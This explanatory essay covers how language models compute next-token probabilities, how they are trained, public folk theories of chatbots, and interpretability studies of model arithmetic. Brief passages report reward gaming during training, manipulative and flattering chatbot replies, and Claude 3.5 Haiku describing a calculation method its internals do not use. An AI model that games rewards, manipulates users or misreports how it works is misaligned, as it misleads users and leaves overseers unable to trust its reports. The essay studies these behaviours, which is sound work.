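# Simplified accounts of how neural networks work, and how they affect judgements of AI risk

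## How a language model works, and what a mental model of it is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around these models, and so are the "agents" that write software or handle customers' requests. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers from data, rather than a person writing them by hand. Few of the people who use or regulate these systems have studied the arithmetic. Most rely on a simplified account, a short public description such as "it looks the answer up" or "it just predicts the next word" that leaves out most of the process. Which account people hold partly determines what they conclude about the reliability and dangers of AI. Judging these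 accounts requires some knowledge of what they omit.

### From a text to the next word

Before training, developers fix a vocabulary of *tokens*, the units of text that the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The usual way to build the vocabulary is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) show this in *Large Language Models* with the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so replacing it with a new symbol, "d", gives "dcddc". Replacing "dc" with "e" then gives "ede". After many such merges over a large body of text, the most common words are single tokens and rarer words are split into several tokens. The vocabulary ends up with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

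The adjustable numbers are the *parameters*, or *weights*. Even a fairly small model has billions of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a map from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. In other words, the model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every token that could follow it. The parameters determine those probabilities.

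*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a customer-service agent scores a possible next token. The text so far is "refund order please". The network replaces each token with a list of numbers, and an operation called attention then blends the lists, so that the last position carries information from the earlier ones. In one such blend, the weights for the last position are 30.9% on "refund", 44.0% on "order" and 25.1% on "please". After many layers of this and other arithmetic, the last position holds the list (1.0, 0.5). Each candidate for the next token also has a list, learned in training. To score a candidate, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and adds a learned constant. The candidate "Look up the order" has the list (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so it scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5.

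The toy vocabulary has only four candidates, each a phrase that a real vocabulary would split into several tokens. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so every probability is positive and together they sum to one.

| Candidate | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
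|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0.869 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.043 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.079 |

Once the network has produced these probabilities, a small separate procedure, the decoder, chooses the next token. It can take the most likely token every time, or it can sample. To sample, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into stretches of length 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, one for each candidate. A draw of 0.41 lands in the first stretch, and the agent looks up the order. A draw of 0.70 lands in the second, and the case goes to a human. A setting called *temperature* divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. A low temperature favours the top candidate more strongly, and a high one gives the less likely candidates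 a better chance. The chosen token is then added to the text, and the whole calculation runs again for the next one.

That draw is the only deliberately random step. Given the same text, weights and computing conditions, the network produces the same probabilities, and a computer that repeats the same pseudo-random draws will produce the same answer. Commercial services often give different answers to the same text even with sampling off, partly because other users' requests are processed in the same batch, which shifts the scores very slightly. Each token is chosen from a finite list, but the number of possible continuations multiplies with each choice. With a list of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations twenty tokens long.

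### What training rewards

*Pretraining* is the first stage. The model computes next-token probabilities at every position of a vast body of text, and the procedure compares them with the token that actually came next. The aim is to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a text, T is the number of tokens, and p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t, given all the tokens before it. The sum runs over every position. In an example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a model is given "The dog chased" and assigns "cat" a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. If the next token in the training text is "cat", that position contributes −log 0.659, or about 0.42. If it is "car", the contribution is about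 2.3. The contribution would be zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability nears zero. An algorithm then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, up from 2 trillion for Llama 2.

The loss falls only when the model puts more probability on the token that the text actually contained. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, which affect the loss only so far as they help predict the next token. Baptista and colleagues show that a flexible enough model reaches the lowest expected loss when its probabilities equal the true ones, so if "cat" follows in two cases out of three, the ideal probability for "cat" is two thirds rather than 1. The formula doesn't specify what a network must compute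 internally to get close to that ideal.

A pretrained model continues texts in the manner of its data, which is some way from answering questions helpfully. *Post-training* closes much of the gap. Its simplest form uses examples: developers collect instructions paired with good responses and minimise the same loss on this much smaller set. A second form uses preferences. People compare answers, developers fit a reward function r to their verdicts, and the model then generates whole answers y while training pushes this quantity upwards:

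E[r(y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second measures how far the model's probabilities p have moved from p_ref, the probabilities of the reference model that this stage started from, and β sets how much this counts. Without such a penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers can also base the reward on a task instead of on people's preferences. For example, the reward can be 1 if the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 if not.

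Pretraining scores the model token by token on text it did not write. In training on rewards, the model writes its own answer, still one token at a time, and the answer is scored as a whole. Both stages adjust the same weights. Lin (2026) emphasizes this in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, because it means that post-training changes the original model rather than adding a removable layer on top of it.

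### The model and the product around it

A chatbot user interacts with a *deployed system*, which combines the model with standing instructions from the company, tools such as a search engine, stored files, and filters that can block a question or an answer. Lin identifies three places where such a system can hold information. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training data and stay fixed during use. The context holds the text of the current exchange, up to a maximum length. Logs, user profiles and document collections are stored outside the model, and ordinary software copies passages from them into the context when the passages seem relevant. When a chatbot greets a user with a detail from last month's conversation, software most likely fetched it from one of these external stores.

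Tools let a model's text trigger actions. In the refund example, software around the model treats "look up the order" as a command, queries the shop's database and adds the result to the context. The model then computes the next token from this longer text. In a plain chat, a different draw from the same probabilities may change only the wording of a reply, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that here it can change what happens to the customer.

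The system around a model can change its performance considerably without any change to the weights. Lin cites FreshQA, a test of factual questions, on which the accuracy of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, rose by 32.6 to 49.0% when retrieved documents accompanied the question. Outsiders can also struggle to tell which part of a system causes a given behaviour. In the official app of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, filters interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but the weights also produce refusals. Lin could separate the two causes only because DeepSeek published the weights and outside groups retrained them to refuse less. With most commercial models, nobody outside the company can separate them.

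### Mental models and folk theories

People use complicated devices without knowing this sort of detail, and psychologists have long studied how. Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* described mental models as the internal pictures that people form of the things they deal with, and use to explain and predict what those things will do. He distinguished them from conceptual models, the accurate and consistent descriptions that engineers and teachers devise. The formula for the loss is part of a conceptual model of a language model, while a user typing a question relies on a mental model. Norman thought a mental model need not be correct, but had to work well enough to act on.

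Norman found that mental models were patchy and unstable, and that people's ability to "run" them in their heads was severely limited. His evidence came partly from watching people think aloud while doing sums on pocket calculators. They pressed the clear button several times, even on machines that didn't need clearing, and some explained that a press sometimes fails to register. Following one cautious rule for every calculator spared them from having to remember how the machines differed. Their behaviour also shows that a habit can last for years without anyone checking the belief behind it.

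A *folk theory* is a mental model that many people share, an informal explanation they pick up from daily life or from one another. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) used interviews with Michigan residents to identify two folk theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it, and the furnace runs at one constant rate. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the furnace give out heat faster. One man, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the thermostat to the gas pedal of a car.

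The theories differ on whether a cold house will reach 68°F sooner if its owner sets the dial to 85 instead of 68. According to the valve theory it will, and Bill told Kempton that he might turn the dial up high for a while for this reason. But if the furnace runs at a constant rate, the air reaches 68 at the same moment either way, and the higher setting only keeps the furnace burning past that point. Bill reasoned correctly, but the picture he started with led him to a false prediction.

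Kempton guessed, on thin evidence, that between a quarter and a half of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. He drew on about five of his twelve informants, a Welsh survey of residents in 38 houses (62% expected faster warming from the thermostat's highest setting), and 43 college students in Massachusetts, of whom 24 to 46% would have turned the dial too high, depending on the interviewer's earlier questions. He also had automatic records from two houses in New Jersey. One household changed its setting at bedtime and mealtimes, and the other changed it almost every waking hour, as people might if they thought the thermostat worked like a valve. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, later wrote that the records fitted the two theories nicely. That reading is generous, because Kempton never interviewed either household and allowed that a family quarrel about the temperature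 could produce the same pattern.

Later work has not made it much easier to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022), in *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, tracked radiator settings in 47 flats for a year. They judged that about half of the residents, those who adjusted the setting when the weather changed, used the controls in a way that fits how the controls work. But Kempton had derived the same habit from the valve theory, since a device that regulates itself should not need adjusting when the weather changes.

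The valve theory also gets some things right. It correctly implies that higher settings burn more fuel, and so that turning the heat down at night saves money. The husband of one of Kempton's informants reasoned from the better theory but got this wrong. He argued that reheating the house in the morning would use more fuel than had been saved overnight, because he didn't know that a cooler house loses less heat. A mistaken mental model can therefore answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, and it can succeed where a sound but incomplete one fails, so each prediction has to be tested separately.

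A wrong mental model can be dangerous. Gentner recounts that in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, operators saw high pressure in the cooling system, took it to mean there was too much coolant, and pumped some out. The coolant level was already dangerously low, and the pressure came from coolant turning into steam. Gentner also reports that people can hold two inconsistent models of one subject without noticing, as long as each comes up in a different setting. Novices, for example, give different explanations for why a towel dries and why a puddle dries.

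### Four simplified accounts of language models

Researchers as well as laypeople hold folk theories of language models. Lin uses "folk" for a kind of explanation, whoever offers it, and finds that researchers hold such informal accounts alongside their technical ones. Lin also sorts the common errors into six misconceptions. Four accounts recur in public discussion. The *stored-answers account* is that a model keeps answers or texts and looks them up or copies them. The *next-word account* is that a model only predicts the next word, together with whatever the speaker concludes from "only". The *program account* is that a model follows rules which its makers wrote and can correct line by line. The *person account* is that a model has a human-like mind, with stable beliefs, intentions and feelings.

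## What the public thinks a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. Nearly half said that it looks up the exact answer in a database. The pollsters weighted their sample to represent the country and reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Their report focused on attitudes to AI, but they also released the data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay based on that data, gives the answers to the questions about how chatbots work.

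### Choosing from a list

When asked what chatbots do, 86% of respondents correctly said that they write and answer questions with text. Far fewer chose the technically accurate answer to questions about how the systems learn and respond.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
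| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What is it doing when it responds? | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guessing the next words from learned patterns | 28% |
| | Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

The database and the script are both versions of the stored-answers account, and 66% of respondents chose one or the other. Only 23% thought that people had typed the answers in, so at least 43% of the sample must believe the stored replies came from somewhere else. Many of them may imagine a machine that has saved a copy of the web and now searches it. Respondents chose the program account most often on the learning question, where a third of them picked it.

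Regular users did no better than anyone else on the second question. Among them, 27% chose the answer about next words and 44% chose the one about a database. (One-point gaps are well within the margin of error.) Frequent users did somewhat better on how the systems learn. Practice may not teach people more than that, because typing a question and reading a reply feels much the same whether the words were stored or generated. Many people also use chatbots like search engines. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults under 50 use them to search for information.

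The poll also asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate". About half (51%) knew that it means making things up, while 21% thought it means creating images in its mind and 18% thought it means being overwhelmed by too many questions. Someone can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing the jargon, so the essay goes too far when it concludes that the other half of the public doesn't know that AI can invent things. Only 28% chose the next-word answer, so at least 23% of respondents knew that chatbots make things up and still chose some other account of how they reply. Evidently, people can believe that a chatbot uses a database without believing that everything in its reply is true.

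The four shares for the second question add up to 100%, so none of the respondents were recorded as not knowing. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for, 34% correctly chose "large language model" and 48% said they weren't sure. Knowing an abbreviation is different from knowing a mechanism, but it seems likely that many of Searchlight's respondents were guessing and that "database" was the most familiar word on the list.

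### Finishing the sentence "AI is like"

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, let people answer in their own words. They recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, at about 1,000 a month between May 2023 and August 2024. They lost four of the sixteen months to technical problems. They asked each participant to complete the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works, and to give a reason. They told participants that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking. The researchers disabled pasting and removed 276 answers that were too similar to ChatGPT's. After all their checks, they had 11,790 metaphors.

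To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran a clustering program, which groups similar items and can leave out those that don't fit. The program put about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups. The researchers then read through these and merged related ones, which left 20. For instance, they merged a group about chefs combining ingredients with one about stringing ideas together, and named the result "synthesizer". They assigned each leftover metaphor to the nearest group if it was close enough, and about a tenth of all the metaphors remained ungrouped. The categories therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement about which metaphors belong together.

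Participants most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant (8%), a robot (8%), a computer (7%) and a library (5%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called it a thief. Some participants described a mechanism in detail. One gave a clear version of the stored-answers account, describing a computer loaded with data tagged by keyword, so that using a keyword brings up everything with that tag.

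The team also measured how human-like each metaphor was. For this they used a second language model, which estimated how probable the sentence would be with "he" or "she" in place of "AI", and how probable with "it":

A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

A metaphor counts as human-like if its score is above zero. "AI is a teacher" qualifies because "He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher". Human-like metaphors became 34% more frequent over the study. People increasingly compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The correlation between the month and the share of metaphors was about −0.6 for search engines and −0.92 for computers. These correlations measure how steadily the shares fell, not how far.

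One participant compared AI to a librarian who can recite information about every book on the shelves, and another to a professor who always has the answer. Both comparisons are to people, but they describe a store of knowledge, so it would be a mistake to read the 34% as a shift from the stored-answers account to the person account. As friendly chat products spread, the public may have begun to describe the same imagined store as a person who consults it.

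Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025, also through Prolific, and asked directly how human-like their interactions with chatbots felt. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 45% said the interactions felt slightly human-like, 36% moderately, 5% completely and 12% not at all. This is weak evidence for the person account at best, since a conversation can feel human to someone who is sure that no mind is behind it. Enock and Margetts did not ask respondents how chatbots work, and they opened the survey by explaining that chatbots are computer programs that generate text, speech or images in response to questions.

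Prolific's members are probably more comfortable online than the average citizen, which affects both studies. In the British sample, 93% had used a chatbot, whereas a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, found that 58% of people in the UK had.

### Why the two methods disagree

In Searchlight's survey, 45% of respondents chose the database answer, while search engines and libraries together made up 14% of the metaphors given by Cheng's participants. Part of the gap may come from the subject, since Searchlight asked about a system responding to a prompt and Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general. The surveys also took place at different times. But I doubt that these differences explain most of the gap, because Searchlight's respondents chose an answer, while Cheng's participants had to come up with a metaphor themselves.

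A metaphor usually conveys what AI is good for or how someone feels about it. A person who writes "Swiss Army knife" hasn't described how AI works, and might well choose the database from a pollster's list of mechanisms. Such a list makes everyone pick a mechanism, including people who had never thought about one.

The next-word account shows the same difference. More than a quarter of Searchlight's respondents picked it from the list, but none of the 20 groups of metaphors is about prediction. At least one of Cheng's participants did write that AI is a computer predicting the next word, and added that it has no understanding. It seems that many more people can recognise this account than would come up with it themselves.

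Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults an open question in February 2026: which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI? Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction and 3% named search engines. These answers are examples of AI, and someone who answers "ChatGPT" may hold any of the four accounts.

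These questions don't quite measure a mental model in Norman's sense, because people can answer them without predicting what a chatbot will do. Kempton got closer with thermostats, because people who hold the feedback theory would set the dial differently from people who hold the valve theory. A comparable question for chatbots would be whether two people who type the same question will get the same words back. Someone who really believes a chatbot looks up an exact answer in a database should say yes, but someone who picked "database" only because no other option seemed better might not.

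### What interviews add

Interviewers can ask people what they mean. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which people solved tasks with ChatGPT while thinking aloud and were asked, "How do you think ChatGPT generates responses?" The question is about the mechanism, and it doesn't supply a list of answers or call for a figure of speech.

The four accounts leave out where a user's information goes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how people picture this in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*. They took 21 people through a hotel booking with ChatGPT, which used an extension from the travel company Expedia, and with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search. After each booking, the participants drew the flow of data and explained their drawing. The researchers found four mental models, which differed in the chatbot's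 role. In the one they call "Representation", the chatbot stands for its parent company.

Participants had simpler and more uniform pictures of how the ChatGPT arrangement worked, and they trusted it more, although people generally trust a company's own services more than an outsider's. Wang and colleagues attribute the trust to the simpler picture. Their design can't establish this because the outside extension always came with ChatGPT and the in-house one always with Gemini, so participants' feelings about Google could have produced the same result.

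People may also change their account of a chatbot when it gives a nonsensical reply. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, found that users with a background in computer science, or long experience of language models, treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny. Some of the people who tell a pollster that a chatbot consults a database might therefore switch to something like the person account when it produces nonsense, much as Gentner's novices switched between explanations.

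How people explain a chatbot's behaviour affects whom they hold responsible for it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined reactions to manipulative chatbot replies. When a chatbot flattered them or sounded authoritative, some participants thought the system itself was intentionally trying to persuade them. Participants blamed the model, its designers or themselves, depending on how they explained the replies.

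### Accounts and trust

Cheng and colleagues also measured trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, then used regression to see how much of the variation between people they could predict. Demographics, the date and how often a person used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 kinds of metaphor raised this to 15%, and adding scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the total was 18%, and the same background variables accounted for 10 percentage points of it. In the abstract, Cheng and colleagues attribute the totals to the metaphors and the scores, but more than half of each comes from the background variables.

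The warmth and competence scores, which predicted participants' answers better than the kinds of metaphor did, come from comparing each metaphor with lists of words that psychologists associate with those qualities. The method is rough and, for example, rated "Shoddy thief" as warm. The scores also reflect participants' opinions of AI, not only their ideas of how it works. A participant who compares AI to a wise old friend with very helpful advice has more or less said that she trusts it, so it is unsurprising that the scores correlate with answers about trust.

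Even a strong correlation between people's metaphors and their trust in AI would not show which came first. People who trust AI may choose kinder metaphors for it, and frequent use may lead people both to trust AI and to describe it differently. The order of the questions could matter too, since participants wrote their metaphor just before they rated their trust. Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot support causal conclusions, and only studies that randomly assign people different accounts can separate these possibilities.

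In the British survey, too, chatbot use was the strongest predictor of trust. On the six topics Enock and Margetts asked about, weekly users' odds of trusting a chatbot's information were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other respondents. Yet in the Searchlight poll, regular users chose the database answer about as often as everyone else. The surveys cover different countries, but if the pattern holds in both, belief in the database can't be why regular users are more trusting.

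A March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Only 21% of Americans said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, although 51% used AI for research. If Searchlight's 45% still held then, more than half of the people who believed in the database lacked that degree of trust, even if everyone who had it was a believer. In the British figures, 63 to 71% trusted chatbots at least "somewhat" on every topic except personal relationships, but only 16 to 24% trusted them "very much" on those topics. Respondents trusted online search more than chatbots on all of those topics.

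## The belief that answers are stored and looked up

The stored-answers account, which two-thirds of Searchlight's respondents chose in one form or another, can describe different machines. The simplest is a table with prompts in one column and replies in the other. A searchable database is more flexible, because it can hold ordinary documents and return the closest match for a question that nobody has asked before. The writer Ted Chiang made a subtler version famous in February 2023, with an essay in *The New Yorker* that compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file is smaller than the original image because it leaves out fine detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with an approximation. On this analogy, a language model keeps a compressed copy of its training text and fills the gaps with plausible wording. An argument that rules out the table may not rule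 out the database or the compressed copy.

### Too many prompts for a table

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different prompts of twenty tokens. One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 8 billion (8 × 10⁹) parameters. A model a thousand times larger would still have far fewer than one parameter per prompt.

Almost all of those prompts are gibberish. But if only ten of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ sensible prompts, or about 12 billion for every parameter in the Llama model. Its training text of fifteen trillion tokens contains at most fifteen trillion passages of twenty tokens, which is one for every 6.7 million sensible prompts. A model therefore has to answer prompts that its training text doesn't contain.

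This rules out a table of whole prompts, but not a database. A search engine can also handle queries it has never received, because it looks for a close match rather than an identical one.

A model's answers alone can't show whether it looks them up or reasons its way to them. In his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism", the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose makers had written down every sensible conversation of a limited length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass for an intelligent person, but Block argued that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it showed belonged to the people who wrote the conversations. The same method could in principle reproduce any behaviour with a finite number of inputs and outputs, since someone could list them all.

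The counting argument shows that nobody could build Block's machine at a useful size. But the argument depends on the size of the model, which can't be determined from the transcript. Every model is also a lookup table in a trivial sense. If the decoder always takes the most likely token and computing conditions stay the same, each prompt has one fixed reply, so a person could in principle list all the pairs. The same is true of a pocket calculator, and the list wouldn't explain how the calculator works. To find out how a network gets from prompt to reply, researchers have to examine the numbers inside it and see what happens when they change them.

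### A small network that learned to add

Chiang himself saw an alternative to storing answers. He wrote that the best way to compress a file containing a million sums is probably to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. Arithmetic is therefore a good test, because a network could either store the answers or find a procedure.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network added numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping round at 113, so 100 + 30 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. A table of the training pairs would contain no answers for the other pairs, and guesses would be right less than 1% of the time.

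At first the network did no better than such a table. It quickly got every training pair right but kept failing on the pairs it hadn't seen. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found that it adds numbers by rotating round a circle. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 evenly spaced round the edge. Then 100 sits at 318.6° and 30 at 95.6°. The two angles add up to 414.2°, which is one full turn plus 54.2°, and 17 sits at 54.2°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles x and y with an identity from school trigonometry:

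cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer. The cosine of the difference between two angles is 1 if they match and smaller if they don't, so the right answer gets the highest score.

With one circle the margin would be thin, because 18 would score 0.998 against 1 for 17. The network gets round this with five circles, on which the numbers appear in different orders. For numbers a and b, the score of a candidate answer c is roughly a weighted sum of five terms:

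cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

If the five terms counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 18 would score about −2.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing frequencies from the network's output. When they removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, it improved slightly. If the network had stored thousands of separate answers, those answers would have been spread over all the frequencies, and most would have survived the loss of five.

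For about the first 1,400 passes, however, the network only memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 it built the circular procedure alongside the memorised answers, while its test results stayed poor. It then lost the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this last step to weight decay, a part of the training method that constantly shrinks the weights. The procedure needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks' results on unseen pairs never jumped. With enough training pairs, the networks learned to handle seen and unseen pairs at about the same time. A network can therefore store answers, calculate them, or do both for a while, depending on how much data it gets and how its developers train it.

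Later work has built on *Progress measures*. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that generates images. But these are small networks trained on a single task, and a language model might do sums quite differently.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the company traced how it handles a range of prompts, including "36+59=", and reported the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated jobs, so the team trained a substitute with 30 million simpler units, called *features*, that approximately reproduces the model's internal activity. They mapped which features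 influenced which others, then checked the map by suppressing or activating features in the real model.

Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 through two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the total, adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a total that ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

The team calls the features in the middle of each pathway "lookup table" features, and for the last digits the name is literal. The model has memorised, as schoolchildren do, that last digits of 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. But a table of last digits needs only 100 entries, while a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, considers whether the model had memorised massive addition tables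 and rejects the idea because of these pathways.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active well outside arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the minute an observation ended. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so the model predicted 45. The feature was also active in a list of references, where the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model was adding rather than recalling a memorised reference.

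Facts can work in a similar way. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates features for Texas and combines them with features for capitals to reach Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found a more direct route from the question to Austin, in parallel with the two-step one. The stored-answers account is right that the model holds the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but it leaves out that the model can combine this fact with another to answer a question about Dallas.

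The team then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The tracing showed no sign of this method, and the team found the same features when they traced the longer conversation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but separately learned to do sums as training adjusted its weights. A chatbot's description of its own method, including a claim that it consulted a database, may therefore reflect what people have written on the subject more than how the chatbot works.

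The team estimates that its method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published cases are successes. Each diagram shows only part of the activity, so the model may do some carrying that the method missed. The experiments in which the team changed a feature and the answer changed with it are stronger evidence, because they were done on the model itself. They show that the small lookup table affects the answer, but other parts of the model may affect it too.

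### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for a general method of arithmetic in four open models and didn't find one. For a problem such as 226 − 68, they found many neurons that each respond to some simple property of the numbers. One becomes active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether a number is even. No single neuron identifies 158, but their small contributions add up to give 158 the highest total. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

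In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons in each of sixteen layers, or 3,200 in all, were enough to handle a given arithmetic operation. The researchers could match 91% of these to a type of rule they had defined. They studied additions of whole numbers with a total of 1,000 or less. There are about half a million of these, so the model can't be giving each sum its own neuron. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer.

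The rules can also fail. On the problems the model got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the right answer a weaker total push, even though there were slightly more of them than on the problems it got right. Unlike a person who has mastered long subtraction and can apply it to any pair of numbers, a model that relies on overlapping rules can get one problem right and a very similar one wrong. Users therefore cannot infer from a run of correct sums that the next one will be correct.

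Nikankin and colleagues also examined snapshots of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training. Nanda's small network had replaced one method with another, but Pythia built up its rules gradually and already relied on them in the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic. The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers, though they describe the rules themselves as memorised. The stored-answers account is therefore partly right about these models, but they store thousands of fragments of arithmetic instead of complete answers.

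Claude's pathways look much the same in detail, since "near 92" and "ends in 5" are narrow rules too. The two teams disagree mainly about how neatly the parts fit together, and their different methods explain some of that. Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose types of rule that people can recognise, and that their models process a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that processes one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method. A deployed system can also pass the sum to a calculator program, in which case the answer doesn't depend on the model's own arithmetic.

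### How much text the weights can hold

Even if models calculate some answers, they must still store a great deal, because facts such as the capital of Texas can't be calculated. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models store in *How much do language models memorize?*. They measured memorisation by how much a model helps to shorten a compressed file. A compression program can use a model's probabilities to encode text, so that a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The model gives high probabilities to text it has memorised, so that text takes up very little space.

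General knowledge of language also shortens the file. Morris and colleagues therefore use a reference model to stand in for general patterns, and count only the saving beyond what that model could achieve as memorised. Their example is a question in the training text about the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that answers correctly may have memorised that line or may be able to do the multiplication.

To find the most a network can memorise, researchers trained networks on random tokens. Each token was drawn with equal probability from a list of 2,048, so it took 11 bits to encode, and a sequence of 64 took 704. Random text has no patterns to learn, so if a trained network makes the text encodable in fewer bits, the reduction must come from memory. The networks memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total reduction rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

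Other experiments have given lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts instead of random tokens and estimated about 2 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris's approach but with random labels, and found about 0.8 bits. The figure evidently depends on what the network has to memorise and how researchers train it.

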